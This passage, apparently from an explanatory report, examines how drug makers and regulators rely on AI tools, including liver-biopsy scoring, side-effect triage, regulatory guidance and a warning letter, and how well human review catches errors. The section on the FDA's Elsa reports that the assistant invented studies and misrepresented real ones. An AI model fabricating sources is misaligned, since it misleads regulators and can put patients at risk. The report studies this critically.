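Random disagreement of this sort makes effective drugs look less effective. Suppose 30% of patients on a drug truly improve, compared with 15% on a placebo, and readers classify 80% of patients correctly. The trial will show improvement in 38% of the drug group and 29% of the placebo group, which shrinks a 15-point benefit to nine points. With 90% classified correctly, the figures are 34% and 22%, a 12-point benefit, and the trial needs about half as many patients to detect it as it would at 80%. More accurate scoring could prevent some wrong "stop" decisions.

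#### How PathAI built and tested it

PathAI trained the tool in two stages. First, the software learned to find features in biopsy images from more than 116,000 annotations by 76 pathologists. It then learned to convert those features into scores, using readings by ten liver specialists. In this second stage, it estimated and corrected for each specialist's tendency to score high or low.

The main test used 1,501 biopsy cases from three drug trials. Panels of expert pathologists supplied the reference scores, with two reading each case and a third breaking ties. PathAI then compared those scores with scores from pathologists working alone and pathologists using AIM-NASH. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) reports the results as weighted kappas, which count larger disagreements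 more heavily. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Inflammation | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ballooning | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The tool clearly helped pathologists score inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which they disagree most, but made no real difference to the other two. PathAI had decided in advance that assisted scores could be worse by a kappa of at most 0.1, and the scores for all four features met that limit.

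The last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that the pathologists rarely improved on the software's scores. When several pathologists used AIM-NASH on the same 79 slides, every pair agreed perfectly on inflammation, presumably because they left the software's score unchanged. Without the tool, their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.47. The software's inflammation score agreed only moderately with the expert panel. Consistent scores are useful in a trial, but agreement between pathologists who accept the same software score isn't independent confirmation of it.

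#### Weak spots

Three weaknesses matter for anyone relying on the tool. The first concerns mild disease. Fewer than 1% of the test cases had no fibrosis, and EMA could not rule out a loss larger than the 0.1 limit in the tool's ability to separate stages 0 and 1 from the rest.

AIM-NASH also puts more patients into fibrosis stages 2 and 3, the usual range for enrolment. It correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients in those stages than pathologists did alone, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the patients outside them. If 1,000 people are screened and half are eligible, a trial using the tool would find about 47 more eligible patients and admit about 43 more ineligible ones. Some of those 43 would take an experimental drug for a disease stage that the trial wasn't designed to treat. This risk is plausible, but the errors in the test harmed nobody because the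 slides came from trials that had already enrolled their patients.

The most important gap is that PathAI mostly compared AIM-NASH with single pathologists, although trials often use a panel, which AIM-NASH with one pathologist is meant to replace. EMA noticed this and asked for more analysis, so PathAI compared the tool with a second panel's consensus. The tool's agreement was somewhat lower but stayed within the limit, which EMA accepted as reassuring.

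PathAI also rescored several finished trials with the software alone. In a Phase II trial of the drug pegbelfermin, the software's scores showed a statistically significant effect that the original pathologist's readings had not. This could be due to less random error or to luck. A sponsor free to pick whichever reading looked better would produce false successes, so a trial's protocol has to name the scoring method before anyone sees the results.

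#### What the regulators accepted

EMA's human medicines committee adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH in February 2025. According to VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*, the opinion was the committee's first on an AI-based method and allows it to accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when assessing new MASH drugs. On 8 December 2025, AIM-NASH also became the first AI drug development tool qualified by the FDA. The agency based its decision on studies showing that pathologists using the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did (FDA, 2025).

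The European opinion covers only the scoring of biopsies in Phase II and III trials of MASH, by one central pathologist using the tool, from slides scanned on the Aperio AT2 scanner. It applies only to the current, locked version of the software. If PathAI makes a major change, such as adding a lot of new training data, it may have to apply again.

The pathologist has to confirm that the sample is good enough to score, look for anything else wrong with the liver, and accept or reject each of the four scores. FDA says pathologists are fully responsible for the final interpretation. But under the procedure the European regulator accepted, the pathologist is expected to accept the software's score if their own would differ by one point. If the difference is two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two can't agree, the first one's scores stand. One-point disagreements occurred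 in 15% to 22% of test cases, and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2%.

This rule keeps pathologists' individual habits out of the scores, and test results give it some support, since the software agreed with the experts at least as well as a typical pathologist did. The rule also means that pathologists will catch gross errors and bad samples but few of the one-point errors that decide enrolment and success. Those errors should affect the drug and placebo groups about equally, unless the drug changes liver tissue in a way that causes scoring errors. EMA advises drug companies to compare the drug's effect based on the software's scores alone with its effect when human readings replace the scores that pathologists rejected.

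A company that follows these conditions is not over-relying on AIM-NASH, because it is using the tool for the task PathAI tested it on. It would be over-relying if it used a different scanner without new tests or treated a retrained version as the same tool. A hospital would also be over-relying if it used the tool to diagnose patients, a use neither regulator has approved through this process.

### How AI triage can miss a serious side effect

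Once a drug is on sale, its maker receives reports of possible side effects from doctors, pharmacists and patients, sometimes tens of thousands a year. Companies use AI to sort these reports because their number keeps growing and the deadlines are strict. This work is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drug safety.

Suppose a pharmacist writes to a company that a woman taking its new arthritis drug "went yellow and spent two nights on the ward". The report goes through five steps:

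1. Intake: software extracts the patient, the drug, the event and the person reporting it.
2. Seriousness: the company decides whether the event was fatal or life-threatening, involved a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or was medically important in some comparable way.
3. Expectedness: staff check whether the drug's official product information already lists the reaction.
4. Causality: a medical reviewer considers whether the drug could have caused it, looking at the timing and at the patient's other drugs and illnesses.
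5. Deadline: in the United States, a company has 15 calendar days to send the FDA a report of a serious, unexpected event involving a marketed drug. Non-serious events can generally wait for a periodic report.

The woman's jaundice counted as serious because she stayed in hospital. If the product information doesn't mention liver damage, it was also unexpected, and the company has 15 days to report it to the regulator. But software that has learned to look for words like "hospitalized" may miss "on the ward" and label the report "not serious". The report then goes into a non-urgent queue, where the deadline can pass before a doctor sees it. If that happens, it is an omission error, because nobody decided that the liver damage was unimportant.

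#### Counting the missed cases

Take a company with 50,000 reports a year, of which 10,000 are serious. Its software has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it recognizes 95% of the serious ones, and it correctly labels 90% of the rest. (These figures are illustrative.)

| | Labelled serious | Labelled not serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 9,500 | 500 |
| Not serious | 4,000 | 36,000 |

The software misses 500 serious reports a year. These make up only about one in 73 of the 36,500 reports labelled "not serious", so staff reading those reports could easily conclude that the label is reliable and stop looking carefully.

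If the 500 misses are scattered at random, they may do limited damage. Suppose the safety team investigates a drug when it has ten serious reports of liver injury, and 12 arrive. At 95% sensitivity, the chance that the software catches at least ten is about 98%. But software errors tend to cluster. If the software misses 60% of the reports in which patients describe jaundice in everyday words, and all 12 are of that kind, the chance of catching at least ten falls to about 0.3%. The extra misses would hardly change the overall sensitivity, since they amount to about seven reports in 10,000, so a company that checks only the average would not notice that the software was missing reports of liver injury.

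A wrongly labeled report stays in the database, where a later count of liver problems may pick it up, and a follow-up letter from the hospital may correct the label. The main danger is that doctors go on prescribing the drug without a warning in the meantime.

#### Human oversight and sampling

The fullest guidance on this problem comes from Working Group XIV, which the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) formed from drug companies, regulators and academics. The group first met in May 2022 and published its report on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*. The report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), lists misclassified events and missed signals among the ways poor AI could put patients at risk. It presents these as possibilities, so they count as plausible risks.

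CIOMS bases the amount of oversight on how much harm an error could do and whether the software works unchecked or together with a person. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who makes the decision together with the machine, from a "human on the loop", who checks the machine's result. For the arthritis report, a human in the loop would be a trained reader who sees the software's suggestion while deciding whether the case is serious. Having humans on the loop might mean that staff check a sample of the software's labels.

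Neither arrangement guarantees much by itself. If readers go through all 36,500 "not serious" reports and catch 90% of the 500 missed cases, 50 would remain. If the label makes them less alert and they catch only half, 250 would remain, and the company would still have paid for 36,500 readings. The report warns that automation bias can be a particular problem when a system has done well in validation. In breast screening, readers overlooked cancers that AI had missed, which suggests that the danger is real.

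Rereading a random sample of the "not serious" pile, with the label hidden, takes less work. In a 1% sample of 365 reports, staff would expect to find five missed cases, or about ten if the software's sensitivity had fallen to 90%. Chance alone could produce a difference that small, so a sample of this size will catch a collapse in sensitivity but could miss a slow decline. Estimating the sensitivity to within one percentage point would take roughly 5,500 rereadings. A company can make better use of the same effort by also sampling heavily where a miss would be most dangerous, such as among reports that involve a new drug or mention the liver in any wording.

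CIOMS recommends setting acceptable performance levels before the software is used and continuing to measure performance afterwards, because a model that performs well at first can get worse as the reports change. It also suggests adding extra examples of rare events to test sets, since an ordinary sample may contain too few to measure anything. This helps measure sensitivity, but the higher base rate inflates other measures, such as the share of "serious" labels that are correct. That share would be about 90% in a test set where half the reports are serious, but only 70% in the company's real reports, where one in five is serious.

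The working group also points out that people make mistakes. If tired readers catch 92% of serious reports, software that catches 95% would find 300 more a year, and refusing to use it would be under-reliance. But a company can't know this unless it has measured its own staff's accuracy as well as the software's.

### Elsa, the FDA's assistant

Drug companies use AI to help prepare documents for regulators, who now also use AI to read them. Moderna's chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that one of the company's GPTs searches through research to draft answers to regulators' questions, cutting a job of several weeks to minutes. In June 2025 the FDA launched a language-model assistant, Elsa, for all its staff. The agency said Elsa could help summarize side-effect reports, compare product labels and speed up reviews of trial plans.

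In July 2025, CNN reported that Elsa had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. Its sources were current FDA employees, who spoke anonymously, and documents it had seen. Staff also said the assistant was useful for routine jobs such as meeting notes, but that they could not trust anything they lacked the time to check.

The FDA's leaders mainly disputed how serious the problem was. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, told CNN that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could produce made-up information, as other language models do.

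Employees noticed the invented studies, and CNN did not describe any that had affected a decision about a drug. But employees could report only the errors they caught, so their reports are weak evidence of how often errors went unnoticed.

An invented study is also easier to catch than a misreported result, because a reviewer who searches for the study will find nothing. Checking still takes time. If 2% of a model's citations are false, a summary with 40 citations has a 55% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each of the 40 needs 80 minutes. Checking for misreported results takes longer, because the reviewer has to read the studies. The physicians who used CORA had trouble with this kind of error, when a passage looked relevant but did not support the answer.

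The FDA said that more than 70% of its staff had voluntarily used Elsa by December 2025. That month, it also gave employees access to AI agents, which can carry out multistep tasks, and said that using them was optional and subject to human oversight. The agency says that its models do not learn from the data companies submit, which protects trade secrets but does not make the models' output more accurate.

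Making the tool optional is a weak safeguard too. Sceptical reviewers can avoid Elsa, but the reviewers most likely to miss an invented study are those who trust it and choose to use it. A stronger rule would require anyone who puts an AI-generated claim into a drug review to open the source and record the page that supports it. The FDA's draft framework for judging AI models doesn't address this problem because it covers the evidence companies submit, not the agency's own assistants.

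## What regulators require before AI output is relied on

The FDA's rules for the AI evidence that companies submit are still proposals. The main draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The amount of testing a model needs depends on the job it will do. In FDA guidance, "should" means a recommendation, and companies may take a different approach if it satisfies the law.

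### How the FDA would judge a model

The FDA proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model will predict, how people will use the output, and what other evidence they will consider with it.
3. Rate the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is good enough for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results, including any departures from the plan.
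7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

What regulators require depends largely on the context of use. A model that predicts liver damage might help a chemist rank molecules, or it might replace an animal study. Even if the software is identical, accuracy that is good enough for ranking could be far too low for replacing the study.

The risk rating combines two judgements. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, considering both how severe the harm is and how likely. The FDA illustrates the ratings with two invented drugs:

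| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after dosing? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the model does | Predicts each participant's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
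| Risk | High | Medium |

The low influence rating for Drug B is debatable. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and staff measure 50 vials per batch, they have about a 5% chance of finding an underfilled one. Measuring a sample is a good way to notice that the filling machine has drifted, but the software is practically the only check on an isolated bad vial.

### Sending trial participants home

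In earlier trials of Drug A, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after dosing because the drug can cause a dangerous reaction, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and to send those rated low-risk home. The model's influence is high because its prediction alone would determine who goes home. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment.

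The FDA ends the example at step 3. To see what the later steps might involve, suppose the new trial has 1,000 participants, 20 of whom will have the reaction, and 700 are sent home based on the model's predictions. If the model identifies 95% of those who will react, one of the 20 goes home. If it identifies only 70%, six do. Overall accuracy would barely differ, at about 72% in the first case and 71% in the second, so the sponsor's plan needs a separate limit on missed reactions.

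For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask how the software works, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. It also wants tests on separate data, with a confidence interval for every performance figure. Drug A's sponsor would probably struggle with the confidence intervals. If it has set aside data on 400 earlier participants, eight of whom had the reaction, a model that caught all eight could still have a true miss rate as high as 31%. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses no more than 5% of reactions, the sponsor would need it to catch 59 out of 59. If 2% of participants have the reaction, finding 59 cases would take almost 3,000 participants.

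Unlike a company testing a tool for go/no-go decisions, the sponsor knows what happened to the people who would have been sent home based on the model, because everyone in the earlier trials stayed in hospital. Once the model is in use, the sponsor will lose some of this information because nobody will be closely watching the people sent home.

If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can collect more data, test the model more rigorously, build a different one, add safeguards or bring in other evidence. It can also narrow the model's use or abandon it. For example, suppose four in five reactions begin within six hours. The sponsor could keep everyone for six hours and then send the low-risk group home. Even if the model missed 31% of the reactions, about one person would react at home, compared with six if the low-risk group left immediately. Most participants would still avoid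 a night in hospital.

The sponsor might instead have a doctor approve each "low risk" label. A doctor who examines the participant adds evidence and reduces the model's influence, but one who sees only the label leaves that influence unchanged. For models with a "human in the loop", the FDA recommends testing how well the person and the model perform together, not just the model alone. This is the draft's most useful recommendation on human review, but the FDA doesn't explain how to run such a test or how good the result should be.

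### Still a draft

The FDA had not finalised its January 2025 draft guidance by 20 October 2026. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version among the year's entries up to that date, and the drug centre's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still called the guidance a draft in June.

Many of the people responsible for the agency's AI work have left. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, have departed. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, said it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work.

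Related guidance has progressed faster. In June 2026 the FDA listed ICH M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development, as final. ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. M15 expressly covers AI models and sets expectations for testing them and describing the limits of their training data, according to *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

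The FDA's device centre is considering a similar approach to risk for generative AI in medical devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), another law firm's newsletter, describes an August discussion paper that rates risk by how independently the software acts and what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. The paper doesn't cover drugs.

A final version of the drug guidance may also have a different title, so a search for "artificial intelligence" could miss it. According to the FDA (2026), federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead, under an executive order.

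The FDA is still judging individual tools despite the delay. It qualified AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool, in December 2025. Companies' existing legal duties apply whether or not the guidance is final. The draft's lack of numerical standards is a bigger problem for companies. It recommends stricter criteria for riskier models, but Drug A's sponsor would still have to ask the FDA whether missing 5% of reactions is acceptable. The agency strongly encourages companies to ask early.

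Companies usually keep their documents on drug safety monitoring and show them to the FDA only on request, for example during an inspection. Software that sorts side-effect reports could therefore run for years before anyone at the agency looked at how it had been tested.

### Drug discovery and portfolio decisions

The draft does not cover AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI used for efficiency, such as allocating resources or drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. BenevolentAI's choice of a target for eczema would be excluded as discovery, and Sanofi's use of Plai to decide which programmes to fund would probably be excluded as resource allocation. The draft therefore doesn't cover most of the AI recommendations that determine which drugs are developed.

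In its 2024 reflection paper on AI, EMA argued for treating drug discovery more lightly because the regulatory risk is low, as a poor model mainly harms the company using it. If the results later become part of the evidence for a drug, EMA expects the company to meet the standards for nonclinical studies. This boundary seems sensible because a useless molecule still has to pass laboratory tests and human trials, and reviewing every ranking of 10,000 compounds would leave a regulator little time for other work.

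The strongest objection is that later trials can't correct a wrong recommendation to stop development, because the company then submits nothing for a regulator to review. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* proposes grading validation by risk during discovery. Crowell & Moring also advises companies to check AI-generated discovery evidence by experiment, and warns that AI can fabricate biochemical references and that training data can skew efficacy predictions.

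Regulators could not realistically review every decision to drop a molecule, and forcing companies to defend each one would discourage them from stopping weak drugs. But the models used in discovery can still be inaccurate, and because the guidance leaves discovery out, companies have to test them without a regulator asking for the results.

The same model can also come under FDA oversight when its use changes. For example, a company might use toxicity software to choose among molecules and later cite its prediction as a reason to skip an animal study.

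### The joint FDA and EMA principles

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and EMA published ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. The law firm McGuireWoods describes them as high-level principles that are not formal guidance but may lead to it. The principles apply to AI that generates or analyses evidence in nonclinical studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, so they leave out most of drug discovery.

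The principles largely match the FDA draft. They include a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, good records of the data, and monitoring throughout a model's life. The first principle is that AI should be "human-centric by design". Under the principle on performance, developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, which could reveal that reviewers accept too many wrong outputs. The principles have no separate provisions for language models.

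The principles on data governance and model design are voluntary, so Crowell & Moring overstates their legal force when it says they make traceable, suitable data mandatory. However, other FDA rules require accurate, complete and traceable data in submissions, so a company that ignored the principles could still break the law.

### Annex 22 and language models in factories

The European Union's proposed Annex 22 is much stricter about which models a company may use. It would add a chapter on AI to the EU's rules for good manufacturing practice, the standards that drug factories must meet. The European Commission published a draft in July 2025 and accepted comments until October. The terms described here come from that draft and may differ in the final text.

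The draft addresses critical uses of AI, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it would allow only models that no longer learn once in use and always give the same output for the same input. It would exclude generative AI and language models. A factory could use a fixed image classifier to look for cracked vials, but not a chatbot to decide whether to release a batch.

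This restriction makes testing more meaningful. If a model changes after its test, or can give different answers to the same question, a good test result is weaker evidence of how it will perform later. But a fixed model can still make the same mistake every time. The ban could also cause under-reliance if a language model proved better than people at some critical task, because the factory couldn't use it, however strong the evidence.

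For less critical uses, the draft would allow language models if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable. It also addresses the quality of human review more directly than the FDA draft does. A company that relies on an operator's review to justify testing a model less should monitor the operator's performance as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, staff may have to check every output and record the checks.

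The draft also says that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a factory would have to measure how often its current staff make mistakes.

### ICH M7, where a prediction can replace a laboratory test

For more than a decade, regulators have accepted computer predictions in place of one kind of safety test. The ICH M7 guideline, adopted in 2014, covers impurities that might damage DNA and cause cancer. Making a drug usually leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and testing every possible impurity in the laboratory would take a lot of work.

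The usual laboratory test is the Ames test, which uses bacteria that can't make an essential nutrient. Scientists expose the bacteria to the chemical, then count how many mutate and start growing without the nutrient. Under M7, a company can instead predict the result from the impurity's structure, using two kinds of model. A rule-based model checks for chemical groups that experts know can react with DNA, and a statistical model learns patterns from chemicals with known test results.

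If neither model predicts that the impurity is mutagenic, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic without running the Ames test. An expert can review the predictions where necessary, for example by comparing the impurity with similar chemicals that laboratories have tested. If a model predicts that the impurity is mutagenic and the expert finds no good reason to reject the prediction, the company can run the test or keep the impurity below a set limit. For lifelong treatment, the limit is usually 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of one in 100,000.

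Wrongly clearing an impurity as non-mutagenic can expose patients to far more of it than the limit for mutagenic impurities allows. An ordinary impurity might be allowed at up to 0.15% of a drug, which in a daily dose of 500 mg is 750 micrograms, or 500 times that limit.

#### How often the predictions are wrong

Some of the best evidence that human review can work comes from *In silico methods combined with expert knowledge rule out mutagenic potential of pharmaceutical impurities*, a 2012 survey of eight drug companies by Dobo and colleagues. When software alone predicted that a chemical was safe, it was right 94% of the time. With expert interpretation, that rose to 99%.

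The 94% figure may make the software sound better than it is, because most impurities are probably harmless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 impurities are mutagenic. A model that flags 60% of the mutagenic ones and clears 85% of the others would clear 765 harmless impurities and 40 mutagenic ones. Its "safe" predictions would be right 95% of the time, even though it missed 40 of the 100 mutagenic impurities.

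The software's measured sensitivity is modest. In 2019, Honma and colleagues reported tests of 17 prediction tools on 12,140 chemicals that developers had not used before. Most tools identified more than half of the chemicals that had tested positive. The best overall accuracy was about 80%, close to the rate at which different laboratories agree on the Ames test. Some of the tools' apparent errors may therefore have been errors in the original laboratory results.

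Using a second model helps if it makes different mistakes. In the example above, an independent second model with the same error rates would lower the number of mutagens cleared from 40 to 16, but raise the number of harmless impurities flagged from 135 to about 250. Real models are often trained on the same published tests, so the benefit is probably smaller. Dobo and colleagues found that using several models made little difference to how often a "safe" result was right, and that expert interpretation mattered more. Their data came from companies' own assessments, so the finding is only moderate evidence against M7's requirement for two models.

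#### Why this is hard to copy

M7 lets companies rely on imperfect predictions because it limits them to a narrow question. The models predict the result of one laboratory test, researchers have thousands of results to check them against, and experts can compare a new impurity with familiar chemicals. When the evidence is unclear, a company can run the test and have an answer within weeks. A committee that doubts a forecast of Phase III success can only check it by running the trial.

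The FDA is opening the way for wider use of computer models in place of animal studies. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* describes a September 2026 rule that includes computer modelling in its definition of nonclinical testing. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless serious objections lead the FDA to withdraw it. It doesn't require companies to use such models or approve any particular one.

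A related FDA draft from March 2026 also starts from the context of use. It allows the agency to consider a method without formal validation if the method suits the question and the other evidence supports it. That is reasonable when a model adds to an animal study. If the model is the main reason for skipping the study, the company needs something closer to the evidence behind M7. National Law Review also reports that the FDA warned that accepting a method in one review does not mean approving it for others.

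### The warning letter to Purolea

The clearest official case of over-reliance on AI in the drug industry involves a small homeopathic manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The FDA inspected the firm in October 2025 and sent it a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. The company had told inspectors that it used AI agents to create drug specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA rules.

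The FDA found that the firm had failed to review these documents properly and had sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces drugs that meet their specifications. According to the letter, when inspectors pointed out the missing validation, the owner said she had not known it was required because the AI agent had never told her. The FDA called this "overreliance on artificial intelligence".

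It also fits the definition of over-reliance used here, because there is no sign that anyone had shown the agent to be reliable on drug law. Failing to validate the process was an omission error, since the owner assumed nothing was missing because the software gave no warning.

But AI was only a small part of what was wrong at Purolea. Inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The firm released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and it didn't properly test ingredients at risk of a type of contamination that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit didn't ensure that batch records were reviewed before release. The FDA also said the firm's products for shingles and genital herpes were unapproved new drugs.

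A manufacturer that skipped so many basic checks might have skipped process validation without AI too. The owner also had a reason to blame the software, and the letter doesn't include what she asked the agent or what else it told her. So the case documents over-reliance, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the violations. The case also concerns production rather than a decision about which drug to develop, and the letter mentions no injured patients.

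Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. The FDA says that if the company starts again and uses AI for manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear every output or recommendation. The agency based this on its existing manufacturing regulations, which make the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications, regardless of who or what wrote them.

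That review would catch incorrect statements more easily than omissions. A reviewer might notice that an AI-written cleaning procedure gives the wrong temperature. But if the software never mentions process validation, a reviewer who doesn't know the law could approve the documents without noticing that it is missing. To catch omissions, the reviewer needs to list what the regulation requires and look for each item in the documents. The FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation, which would probably help more than having another person sign off on the AI's work.

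### Does human review catch errors?

Crowell & Moring call human review the legal and regulatory backstop for AI-generated evidence, provided that a qualified person can independently assess whether the output is accurate and complete. That assessment is difficult to make independently. In the mammography experiment, radiologists could look at the image themselves and still accepted most of the wrong grades. But experts checking impurities under M7 seem to have made predictions more reliable, perhaps because they could compare each prediction with tests on similar chemicals.

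Even a reviewer who catches most errors can make the results worse by changing correct outputs. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of a model's errors but overturn 3% of its correct answers. The table shows the outcome over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 24 | 104 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 29 | 49 |
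| 1% | 10 | 6 | 30 | 34 |

These reviewers roughly halve the errors of a poor model, make almost no difference to those of a fairly good one and more than triple those of a very good one. Good models may still need oversight, because the errors people catch may be more dangerous than the ones they introduce. A company that counts only the mistakes its reviewers catch will overestimate how much review helps.

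One remedy is to run a further check when a reviewer disagrees with the model, instead of letting the reviewer's answer replace the model's. Under M7, a reviewer who doubts a "safe" prediction can order an Ames test. If the reviewer is wrong, the company has paid for an unnecessary test but hasn't put a false result in its records. For Drug A, a doctor who doubted a "low risk" label could keep the participant in hospital overnight. A reviewer who can only approve or reject a forecast of trial success has no similarly cheap way to settle the doubt.

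Limiting a reviewer's freedom is sometimes reasonable, as in the rule that pathologists using AIM-NASH must accept its score when theirs differs by one point. But describing their review as a check on every score would make the process seem safer than it is.

Assigning responsibility has some value. Purolea's owner could not excuse the missing validation by pointing to an AI agent, and other manufacturers now have a reason to check the output of their own agents. Crowell & Moring warn that submitting false AI-generated data without checking them may count as misrepresentation even if the company didn't intend to deceive. This gives companies an incentive to pay for careful review, but reviewers may still lack the knowledge or time to do it. If the penalty falls on whoever signed, a company may also collect more signatures instead of improving the review.

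The evidence so far suggests that requiring a person to approve an AI output mostly determines who is responsible for it. Whether the person catches errors depends on their knowledge, what other evidence they have and how easily they can run another test. Regulators could make the requirement more useful by asking companies to report how many errors their reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject. The FDA's recommendation to test people and AI together and the draft Annex 22's requirement to monitor operators are steps toward this.

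Drug factories already use such a test to qualify vial inspectors, giving them sets of vials that include known defects and counting how many they find. A quality unit could test reviewers of AI-written documents the same way, changing a temperature in some documents and deleting a required step from others. If 40 documents contained planted errors and reviewers caught 36, the catch rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The company should report the results for deleted steps separately, because a reviewer who finds every wrong temperature might still miss an omitted step, as Purolea did.
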